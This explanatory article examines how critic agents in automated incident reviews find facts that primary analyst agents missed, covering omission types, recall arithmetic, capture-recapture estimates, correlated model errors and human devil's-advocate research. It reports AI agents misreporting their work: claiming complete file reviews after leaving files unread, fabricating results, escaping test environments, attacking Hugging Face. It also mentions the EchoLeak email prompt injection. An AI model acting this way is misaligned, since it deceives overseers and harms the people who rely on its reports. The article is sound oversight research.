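# Critic agents in automated incident review: how well they find what other analysts missed

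## What a critic does in an automated incident review

An incident review reconstructs what happened in a failure, why it happened, what effect it had and which safeguards failed. Software companies have long held such reviews, usually calling them "postmortems". An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes the usual form as an hour-long meeting a few days after the event, where a group goes over what damage the failure did, how it started and who did what.

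AI agents now both cause incidents and help investigate them. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out actions such as running commands or editing files. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a list of 44 incidents caused by agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, the agent did what its user did not want, and in others it escaped from a test environment or made up its results. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to analyse, and METR (2026) reports delegating much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

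Some pipelines try to compensate for unreliable investigators by adding a critic, also known as a red-team agent, whose job is to find what the others missed or got wrong. Whether this works depends on what the critic sees, what it has to look for, and who decides what to do with its findings.

### From evidence to report

In a hypothetical incident, a company tells a coding agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, and the agent deletes records that it never copied. In this example, a complete and correct review would contain 20 material facts.

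The first step is to collect evidence: the agent's transcript, the database logs, the migration script. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where an investigation often starts from a short ticket with an unreliable timestamp and a recording of several gigabytes. The workflow rewrites the ticket in neutral terms, searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and then builds two shared files. One is a snapshot of every subsystem at those two moments, and the other is a chronological chain of events. Ordinary code does most of the selecting, which more than halved the cost per incident compared with an earlier version in which every analyst queried the recording separately. However, later readers, including a critic, will miss whatever the extraction step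 drops unless they go back to the raw logs, as the Volvo analysts can.

The primary analysts examine the evidence first, and each reports on an assigned question. The invented review has four, covering the timeline, the cause, the impact and the safeguards. They work in parallel and in separate sessions, so that nothing one agent reads or writes enters another's context. Volvo's workflow instead divides the work by method. One analyst builds a fault tree, which runs from the symptom down to the basic conditions that could produce it, another probes for alternative explanations, a third traces the code, and a fourth looks for recent changes that might have introduced the fault. If the ticket contains somebody's theory of the cause, only a fifth analyst sees it. Two of the test cases show why one might want an analyst to consider the theory while the others work without it. In one, a single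 agent working alone followed a misleading theory from the ticket. In the other, only the analyst who had received the theory produced a fully correct explanation.

The critic works after this step or alongside it, though not every pipeline has a critic. None of Volvo's analysts has the job of criticising the others, and a separate assessor only grades the merged explanations before a fixed formula ranks them. In *OpsAgent* (2025), a system for failures in cloud software, a coordinating agent sends each analyst's answer to the other two for comment. This peer review avoids the need for an extra agent, but every reviewer has already produced its own answer.

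*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA, a system with a dedicated critic agent. AIDA sorts security alerts into those worth a human's attention and those it can close. An agent called the Strategist decides what evidence to gather, and another, the Executor, runs the searches. The Strategist must then commit to a written thesis, which proposes a decision and cites the evidence for it. The critic, called the Adversary, challenges the thesis. A Judge weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence, then either decides or orders another round and names the information still missing.

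The Judge is an example of an adjudicator, the person, agent or rule that decides what happens to a critic's claim. This role is easy to leave out of a design, but without it the critic's output is just another list for a busy engineer to read. The report comes last. Volvo's workflow also saves the intermediate files, so an engineer still has a usable timeline if every proposed explanation is wrong.

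### Three jobs under one name

"Find what the others missed or got wrong" sounds like one instruction, but it covers at least three different tasks.

A critic can check whether claims have support by comparing each statement in a report with the evidence cited. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes such a checker for claims about what an agent did. The checker receives only the claim and its accompanying evidence, without the investigation history. This limited input suits the task, but it also means the checker cannot find facts that nobody claimed.

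A critic can instead argue for another explanation. In the migration case, the primary analysts might agree that the agent misread its instructions, and the critic would then make the strongest argument that the migration script was at fault.

A critic can also look for what is absent. The critic in *RMA* (2026), a system for research mathematics, is instructed to list every missing step in a proof. It runs the search three times and keeps a gap only if a majority of the runs find it, because a single run is noisy. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* also checks for missing evidence. If a criterion contains a word such as "all", "every" or "none", the verifier can approve it only with evidence that covers the whole set, and for larger groups of criteria a separate model call checks that coverage. For example, one clean log file isn't enough to establish that "the agent deleted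 no billing records".

Some designers split these tasks among several agents. *Helping Figures Tell their Story! Paper-Grounded Video Generation Explaining Complex Scientific Figures* (2026) describes four critics that each look for one type of fault, including a faithfulness critic and a coverage critic. Other designers give the tasks to a single critic. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a critic that scores other agents' findings and, in a separate task, lists the three most significant gaps in the timeline. AIDA's Adversary objects when the evidence contradicts the thesis or when specific information is missing.

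A critic that removes unsupported claims makes a report more accurate without adding any missing facts. Good results on that task are therefore weak evidence that the critic will find omissions.

### What the critic gets to see

A blind critic reads the evidence without seeing the primary analysts' reports, while a report-reading critic starts from the reports and looks for gaps in them.

The main argument for blindness is anchoring, which means holding to an early explanation after contrary evidence appears. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies this argument to language models, on the grounds that the first output in a session shapes everything after it, and that models tend to agree with what they read and to rate their own text above comparable text from elsewhere. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a way to test part of this. A model grades an answer from 0 to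 5, in one condition with no history and in another with a "prior score" drawn at random from below the passing mark. This score carries no information about the answer, so an independent judge's grades should not follow it. The paper's subtitle states the conclusion that prior scores compromise independence.

Tsegai and colleagues measured how a model's decisions change when it reviews them in the same context in which it made them. They ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 security alerts. With one self-review method, the model changed 16 decisions from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. With another, in which it wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Both methods introduced more errors than they fixed, though a newer model might do better.

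There is little evidence that using a fresh session fixes the problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports data on 30 documents containing 150 known errors. Reviewers in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are right, and reviewers in the original session scored 27.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, and the two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer could see the original request. A fresh session still uses the same model, and similar reviewers tend to miss or misjudge the same things (correlated errors). In the worst case described in *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, agreed that a security flaw existed when it did not.

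Blindness also has drawbacks. A blind critic spends much of its effort on facts the analysts already have, someone must then compare its claims with theirs, and it can't object to the emphasis of a report it never reads. A critic that reads the report can go straight to the gaps, but it may adopt the analysts' view of what the incident was about. AIDA's Adversary is partly blind, since it sees the thesis and the shared evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning.

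### Six kinds of omission

An omission is a material fact, cause or alternative explanation that the review should contain and does not. Omissions arise at different points in the pipeline, and a critic's chance of catching one depends a lot on where. In the invented migration they might look like this:

- Evidence never collected: the database's query log expired before anyone saved a copy.
- Collected but not read: the migration script was in the evidence folder and no analyst opened it.
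- Read but not reported: an analyst's search returned a warning about mismatched row counts, and its report leaves the warning out.
- Reported but played down: the last line of the impact report mentions that some of the deleted records had no backup.
- An alternative explanation not considered: everyone assumed a misread instruction, and nobody tested whether the script had wrongly marked the copy as complete.
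- A contributing condition or failed safeguard not asked about: the safeguards analyst examined the backups, and no analyst's question covered why the agent had permission to delete live data.

Evidence that nobody collected is the hardest case, since a critic with the same files as the analysts can at best notice that something is missing. METR, for example, acknowledges that its datasets lack some of the communication and activity in the Hugging Face attack, and *Diviner* (2026), on a system for diagnosing failures in large-scale infrastructure, lists expiring telemetry among the obstacles to evaluating such work. Noticing the gap is still useful, because agents readily treat an empty search as evidence that nothing happened. Tsegai and colleagues found that when none of an agent's searches returned a record, four of the five methods they studied dismissed at least 88% of the genuine attacks.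 A critic could usefully ask what the analyst searched for and whether that search would have found the evidence had it been there.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks with planted defects. All the files in a task fitted within each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The researchers built the tasks to strain thoroughness, so ordinary reviews may go better. Still, the results suggest first checking for unread files with a script rather than relying on the analysts' own statements about coverage.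 The script can compare the list of evidence files with the analysts' recorded tool calls and print the files that nobody opened, which takes little compute and needs no critic.

In the same experiment, the third kind of omission occurred in about one case in six, where the agent had the whole defect in front of it but did not report it. A second reader of the same files has a fair chance of catching such a defect, but a critic that sees only the finished reports has no evidence of it.

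The advantage reverses for facts that a report plays down, because seeing the problem requires reading the report. A review can also make sensible criticisms without considering alternatives to the main assumption. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that took its whole thesis from a source paper and then reviewed its own work. In the review, the agent conceded that one causal link was an inference but never questioned the thesis, and the work still received full marks.

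### A list of places to look

A critic, too, has trouble finding questions that nobody asked, since neither the evidence nor the reports point to them. A list from outside the case can help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides a suitable one, adapted from methods for analysing human error in fields such as aviation. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (how developers built the agent), contextual factors (the conditions of the particular task) and cognitive errors (where the agent's handling of the task went wrong). The questions in the right-hand column below apply these categories to the invented migration.

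| Category | Place to look | A question about the migration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Training and feedback data | Did feedback in training favour finishing a task over pausing to ask? |
| System | Learning methods | Did a recent round of training weaken the agent's caution with deletions? |
| System | System prompt | Did the standing instructions cover destructive commands? |
| System | Scaffolding (the code around the model) | Should a filter have blocked the delete command? |
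| Contextual | Task definition | Did "move the records" imply deleting the originals? |
| Contextual | Tools | Why did the agent have delete rights, and could it see the script's errors? |
| Contextual | Information | Was the migration guide out of date? |
| Cognitive | Observation | Did the agent overlook the row-count warning? |
| Cognitive | Understanding | Did it take a partial copy for a full one? |
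| Cognitive | Decision-making | Did it consider keeping the old table for a week? |
| Cognitive | Action execution | Did it run the right command on the wrong database? |

For each row of such a table, a critic can check whether the review addresses it and whether anyone collected evidence that could settle it. Ezell and colleagues make the second check practical by matching types of evidence to types of cause. For instance, the user's prompts bear on contextual factors, logs of changes to the system bear on system factors, and the model's reasoning traces and recorded actions bear on all three categories. If the pipeline never requested the change logs, the lack of system factors in its report is little evidence that there were none.

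Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. They could name candidate causes in each category from public information, but could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the malicious commands from genuine requests or had identified them and complied anyway. Deciding between the two would take reasoning traces and detailed logs. A critic's finding is still good if it gives both possible explanations and names the evidence needed to decide between them.

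This approach has limits. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as a label for observable flaws, without claiming that a model has a humanlike mind, and they warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions. They also note that their categories are not exhaustive, and they did not test whether using them improves a review. An older concern about checklists in general is that investigators find what they look for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight investigation manuals, points out that every such manual embodies assumptions about how accidents happen. If the primary analysts worked from the same table, the critic should probably have a different one.

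### Counting what a critic finds

Suppose that the four primary analysts together report 12 of the migration's 20 material facts, and that everything they report is correct. A blind critic then reads the same evidence and makes 16 claims, of which 10 are true. Eight of the true claims repeat what the analysts reported, and two are new.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
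| Recall, primary analysts | share of the true material facts that they find | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Recall, critic | the same, for the critic alone | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Marginal recall | share of the facts missed by the analysts that the critic finds | 2 of 8 = 25% |
| Precision, critic | share of its claims that are true | 10 of 16 = 62.5% |
| Precision, new claims only | share of its new claims that are true | 2 of 8 = 25% |

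A new claim is anything the critic asserts that no primary analyst reported, whether or not it is true. The critic's six false claims must all be new, because the analysts reported nothing false. Together with its two true new claims, that makes eight. The two 25% figures are equal by coincidence, since one is a share of the eight facts the analysts missed and the other is a share of the critic's eight new claims.

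The critic's performance looks quite different depending on the row. It found half of all the facts with a precision above 60%, as a competent analyst might, but eight of its ten true claims duplicate the analysts' work. The adjudicator has to judge the eight new claims, of which only two are true. Accepting all eight raises the review's recall from 60% to 70% but adds six false statements to a report that had none, while rejecting them all means the critic has added nothing.

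Simple counts such as recall also don't show whether a report plays down a fact, because a fact in the last line scores the same as one in the first. They leave out alternative explanations that deserve consideration but turn out to be false, since these were never among the 20 facts. They also give every fact the same weight, whether it is the agent's delete permission or the exact minute of an error message.

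The larger difficulty is that real incidents don't come with a list of the facts a review should find. *Diviner* notes that some incidents are never given a definitive cause, and that postmortems often mix the evidence available at the time with conclusions people reached later. Researchers therefore tend to measure recall where they control the answer, as Smyth and colleagues did by planting defects. A neater method for a critic that reads the report is the seeded omission, in which researchers remove a known fact from a finished report and check whether the critic notices. This method can't test a blind critic, which never reads the report.

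## How much a second reader can add, in numbers

Two reviewers should find more together than either does alone, and a short calculation gives the amount if they err independently. Suppose the first finds a share r1 of the true material facts and the second a share r2. The first misses 1 − r1. If the second reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the first's, it misses the same share of those leftovers as of everything else, so (1 − r1)(1 − r2) of the facts escape both. The rest is their combined recall:

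combined recall = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

In the invented migration incident, the primary analysts had a recall of 0.6 and the blind critic 0.5. The formula gives a combined recall of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, or 16 of the 20 facts, but together they found only 14. An independent critic would have found four of the eight facts that the analysts missed, but this one found two.

| | Critic found | Critic missed | Total |
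| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts found | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Analysts missed | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The critic found 67% of the facts that the analysts already had and 25% of the facts they lacked. The phi coefficient (φ) summarises this kind of table. It is 0 when two readers miss facts independently and 1 when they find and miss the same facts, and here it is 0.41. If two readers have the same recall r, the second one's marginal recall (the share it finds of the facts the first missed) is r(1 − φ), so a correlation of 0.4 removes 40% of what the second reader would have added if their misses were independent.

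Marginal recall is therefore the right measure of a critic. If we know only that the critic found ten facts, the combined review could contain anywhere from 12 facts (all ten were repeats) to 20 (it found all eight of the missing ones). Another critic that finds only six facts, four of them new, has an overall recall of 30%, compared with 50% for the first, but it adds twice as many new facts.

One incident is too little data to estimate a critic's marginal recall precisely, though. Finding two facts out of eight is statistically compatible with a long-run rate from about 3% to 65%. A team would need roughly 30 missed facts, or about four incidents like the migration, to tell a critic with a marginal recall of 25% from one with 50%.

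### Estimating what nobody found

All of this requires the list of 20 facts, which a real review doesn't have. Capture–recapture is a way to estimate the length of the list from the overlap between two independent searches. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark n1 animals, release them, and on a later day catch n2 animals, of which m carry a mark. If the marked share of the second catch equals the marked share of the whole population, then m/n2 = n1/N, and so

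N = n1 × n2 / m

In an incident review, the analysts' 12 facts are the marked animals and the critic's ten true facts are the second catch. The analysts had already found eight of those ten, which suggests that they found 80% of all the facts. The estimated total is therefore 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, but the true total is 20.

Chapman's correction for small samples doesn't fix the estimate. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 13 × 11 / 9 − 1, or about 14.9. The usual 95% confidence interval runs up to about 17, so it excludes the true total. The interval accounts for chance in which facts each reader found, but it assumes that the two readers err independently.

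The error matters more for the number of facts still missing. The reviewers have found 14 facts and six are still missing, but the estimated total of 15 implies that only one is. The table below keeps the same two recalls and changes only the overlap.

| Facts found by both | Found in total | Estimated total | Estimated still missing | Really still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 | 1 |
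| 6 (independent) | 16 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 (the migration) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

The fewer findings the critic adds, the more complete the review appears. In the bottom row, the critic adds none, and the estimate is that none remain. People tend to reason this way informally too. If a second reader goes through the logs and reports the same findings, they assume the review is nearly done. That inference is reliable only to the extent that the readers are independent.

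Readers can produce this pattern without influencing each other. Suppose ten of the 20 facts are easy and ten are hard, and each reader has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reader finds 11 facts, 8.5 of them in common, and the estimated total is about 14. The second reader finds 55% of all the facts but only 28% of the nine that the first reader missed, because eight of those nine are hard. Readers can therefore miss the same things for at least two reasons, because some facts are hard for everybody and because similar readers share blind spots. A critic unlike the first reader can fix the second problem but may do little about the first.

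The method also needs checked claims and a blind critic, one that has not read the analysts' reports. A critic that has read them tries not to repeat the analysts, so its overlap with them is close to zero by design, and the formula gives a huge number or none. False claims also raise the estimate, and counting all 16 of the critic's claims as facts gives 12 × 16 / 8 = 24. Somebody also has to decide when two differently worded claims state the same fact, since every missed match lowers m and raises the estimate.

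### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have worked for decades on a similar problem, estimating how many defects remain after several people have read the same document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects before testing. If testers find 80% of the planted defects, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones. Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find, so the method underestimates how many real defects remain. The same objection applies to omissions planted in an incident report. In 1973 Basin used a second tester instead of planted defects, and treated the defects the first tester found as if they had been planted.

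The method was first applied to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Eick and colleagues, whose work Briand and colleagues describe as the first application, had inspectors search design documents separately before each inspection meeting and estimated the total number of defects from the overlap in their findings. They didn't know the true number of defects in any of the documents, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is weak support, because inspectors who all overlooked the same defects would also find it plausible if the estimate were too low.

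Briand and colleagues ran a much better test, using data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which software professionals read requirements documents of 16 to 27 pages. The documents covered a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software, and each contained between 15 and 29 known defects. Six to eight people had inspected each version. The researchers created many "virtual inspections" by drawing different subsets of inspectors and defects from these records, then compared each estimated defect count with the true count.

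They compared estimators for four models:

- M0: every defect is equally easy to find and every inspector equally able.
- Mt: inspectors differ in ability, but defects don't differ in difficulty. The formula above belongs here.
- Mh: defects differ in difficulty, but inspectors don't differ in ability.
- Mth: both differ.

Overall, the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. The researchers also tried to correct the estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, but this method had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed. They recommended Mh with the jackknife estimator, which relies on how many defects only one or a few inspectors found. For two readers, its simplest version adds half the number of facts that only one reader found to the total found. In the migration that is 14 +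 6/2 = 17, which is closer to 20 but still leaves out half of the facts both readers missed.

Other evaluations mostly agree that the method underestimates the number of defects. Briand and colleagues report an experiment by Wohlin and colleagues in which inspectors looked for 38 language errors planted in a text. The plain method underestimated the total, as did a version that sorted the errors by how many inspectors had found them, while a version with a cruder way of sorting overestimated it. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says the method needs at least four inspectors for suitable results and calls this its main problem, although curve-fitting alternatives had proved less accurate. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which applies the method to bug reports from crowds of testers, cites a systematic review that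 found two estimators for Mh and one for Mt the most effective. Walia and Carver (2008) pointed out in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that earlier evaluations had used documents with a known number of defects, whereas anyone who needs the estimate doesn't know that number.

A usable estimate would need at least four blind readers with the same evidence and the same broad question. An incident review with a single critic has only two readers. The four primary analysts in the migration don't count as four inspectors, because each had a different question. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who specialise have fewer finds in common and those who collaborate have more, and all four models assume that inspectors do neither.

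Even then, the estimate is better treated as a minimum. If four general-purpose readers' findings overlap so little that the formula gives a high estimate of missing facts, the team has good reason to keep looking. A low estimate is a weak reason to stop, particularly when all the readers are language models.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models fail on the same items, which is the quantity that matters most here. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

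The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39, close to the 0.41 in the invented migration. The models were right about 68% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a second model would be right on about 68% of the items the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.39, it would be right on about 41% of them.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

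effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. For two models, the case of one analyst and one critic, it is 1.44. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority vote of all nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent voters. On two other sets of language questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

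Kohli estimates that very little of this comes from some items simply being hard. The simulated voters already did worse on items that divided the human annotators, and this accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between simulation and reality, or 13.5% with a finer division of difficulty. However, Kohli measures difficulty by disagreement among humans, so items that people find easy and language models find hard would count as shared blind spots. That is arguably the right way to count them for someone choosing a critic, since a human reader would catch them and another model would not.

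The answer key is also open to question on pairs that split the annotators. Kohli acknowledges that the majority label there may be only the more popular reading, so nine models that all reject it aren't necessarily wrong. The same problem affects his comparison with people. He estimates that panels of human annotators contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but the annotators' majority defines the right answer, so they can't all be wrong together.

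A critic's contribution also differs from a vote, because one reader's discovery can be enough to put a fact in an incident report, while a lone correct judge on a panel is outvoted. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one, but at least one model was right on the other 949. The majority was right on only 720. The panel therefore contained correct answers to 229 items that voting missed, though with only three possible labels, some of those answers will have been lucky. Pooling findings instead of voting keeps both the correct and the incorrect minority answers, which leaves the adjudicator to tell them apart.

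Models also agree on false answers, which makes the adjudicator's job harder. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the larger leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the smaller one, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. One pair from different companies with no publicly stated link between them, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

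Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong, so these percentages bear on false corroboration, not on how often two models miss the same fact. If an analyst and a critic both assert that an expired password caused the outage, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated witnesses. In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent voters.

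Kim and colleagues also found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models, so two strong models from rival companies may err more alike than two average ones from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, the effect of accuracy was about 5 points, slightly less than that of a shared company.

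Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look similar even when their errors are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA, removes this effect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

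Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two independent models of the same accuracy. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, not just its top choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

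They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, the large version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). An adjudicator that is a language model may therefore be too lenient with a critic built on a similar model and too harsh with one that makes different mistakes.

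It isn't clear how far these findings apply to incident review. The correlations come from multiple-choice and classification tasks, and Kohli warns that they may differ in open-ended work such as code review. An incident reviewer can miss a fact by never opening the log that contains it, which can't happen when the whole input is a pair of sentences. Most of the models tested are also more than a year old. If the tendency of more accurate models to make more similar errors has continued, current models' errors are even more alike, but these three studies don't show whether it has.

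### A different model, different evidence or a different method

Teams that want a more independent critic usually choose a different model. In Kohli's data, switching to another company's model helped a little: errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. If these figures apply to a critic with a recall of 50%, the switch would raise its marginal recall from about 28% to 31%. However, the three pairs with the most correlated errors all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). Kohli didn't pair any model with a second copy of itself, so replacing an identical critic may bring a larger gain. It makes more sense to choose a pair by how much their errors overlap on past incidents than by company.

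Different evidence has better support, from a study on failure logs. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, had models diagnose what went wrong in recorded agent runs. On a benchmark of 148 runs with a median length of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they compared several ways of spending extra effort on Claude Opus 4.8's diagnosis:

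| Method | Score (weighted F1) |
| --- | --- |
| One pass by one model | 0.482 |
| Four passes by the same model, majority vote | 0.430 |
| Four different models, majority vote | 0.431 |
| One model, asked three more times to reconsider | 0.488 |
| One model, asked three more times to challenge its answer and look for unread evidence | 0.543 |

The panel of four models cost more per run than the search for unread evidence and did worse than a single pass. This may be partly because voting can discard a good minority answer. When the model was told to look further, the evidence it read grew from about 20,000 to 24,000 tokens over the four turns, compared with 21,000 when it was only asked to reconsider. The study comes closest to measuring marginal recall in a separate test on 50 longer runs, where one extra turn of searching raised the share of benchmark faults that Opus 4.8 identified from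 5% to 50%, with no false alarms.

On those same 50 runs, GPT-5.5's diagnoses improved from 0.356 to 0.569 whether or not the instruction mentioned unread evidence. But on two benchmarks with short logs, where the first pass had already covered most of the material, the extra turns lowered both models' scores. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.516 to 0.437 on one of them. With little left to read, the models apparently felt the request to challenge their answers as pressure to change them.

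The searcher in this experiment could see its own earlier diagnosis, so it was neither blind nor a separate critic. That should have encouraged anchoring, yet the searcher still improved on the long logs. The improvement fits Smyth and colleagues' finding that agents rarely report defects in lines they haven't read, and it suggests that even a critic running on the analysts' own model can find facts in files the analysts never opened. A reasonable conjecture, which Raj and colleagues did not test, is that a critic assigned to the unread files would have higher marginal recall than one that chose its own reading, since a similar model may skip the same files.

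The case for giving a second reader a different method is mostly conjecture. Kohli found that rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it from 2.18 to 1.94, which means their errors became more alike. But these prompt changes are small compared with giving one reader a fault tree and another the list of recent code changes, as Volvo's workflow does. Seegers and colleagues didn't report how much those readers' errors overlap.

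A method that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement seems the most promising. A script that compares row counts in the two databases can fail in many ways, but there is no reason to expect it to miss the same facts as a language model. Kohli leaves open whether specialist models or mixed panels of humans and models would be more independent. By his formula, lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise nine models from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5.

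## What human dissenters and second readers have achieved

Both kinds of critic existed long before AI agents. A devil's advocate, whom a group appoints to argue against its preferred view, is much like a report-reading critic, because the advocate hears the group's plan before objecting to it. A radiologist who reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray) without knowing a colleague's verdict is a blind critic. The evidence on radiologists is far better than the evidence on devil's advocates, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows which radiologist was right.

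### Experiments on appointed dissent

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published the best-known comparison of devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in 1986, using groups that had to work out a strategy for a business case. With devil's advocacy, part of the group drew up a recommendation and the rest attacked it. With dialectical inquiry, the rest also built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debated. The consensus groups talked until everyone agreed. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and sounder assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the soundest assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily.

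Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups that argued produced better work than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. The explanation seems to be that some of what people know never comes out in a friendly discussion. It is less clear which form of argument works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, tested 25 groups and found that those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to produce a plan.

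Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to the summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe the usual alternative as an expert-based approach without conflict, so the advocate was mostly compared with no criticism at all, which is a fairly easy comparison to win. The experiments also measured the quality of plans and judgments, so they give little indication of what share of missed facts an advocate would find.

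The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a group could get the benefits of disagreement by assigning someone to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments attributed to other people but written in advance by the researchers. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some sessions, another person argued for a high sum, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. Both made the same arguments, so any difference in participants' reactions had to come from whether they believed the dissenter was sincere. Participants then listed their thoughts. The devil's advocate mainly led them to think of more support for their existing view, while the sincere dissenter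 did more to make them consider other views.

In 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested whether a devil's advocate is less effective because participants don't know what the advocate really thinks. They told some participants the advocate's real opinion, which either matched or contradicted the assigned position. They then counted the solutions each group of participants produced and rated their quality. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including the one who believed the assigned position, so being assigned the role apparently weakens the effect of dissent even when the advocate is sincere.

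In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth objects to role-played dissent because nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent can change their mind or refuse to, and the group learns something either way. A role-player will keep objecting however good the answer is, so the group can sit through the objections and move on. Nemeth also says that a dissenter who is wrong can still help, because breaking the majority's unanimity frees others to question the majority's view.

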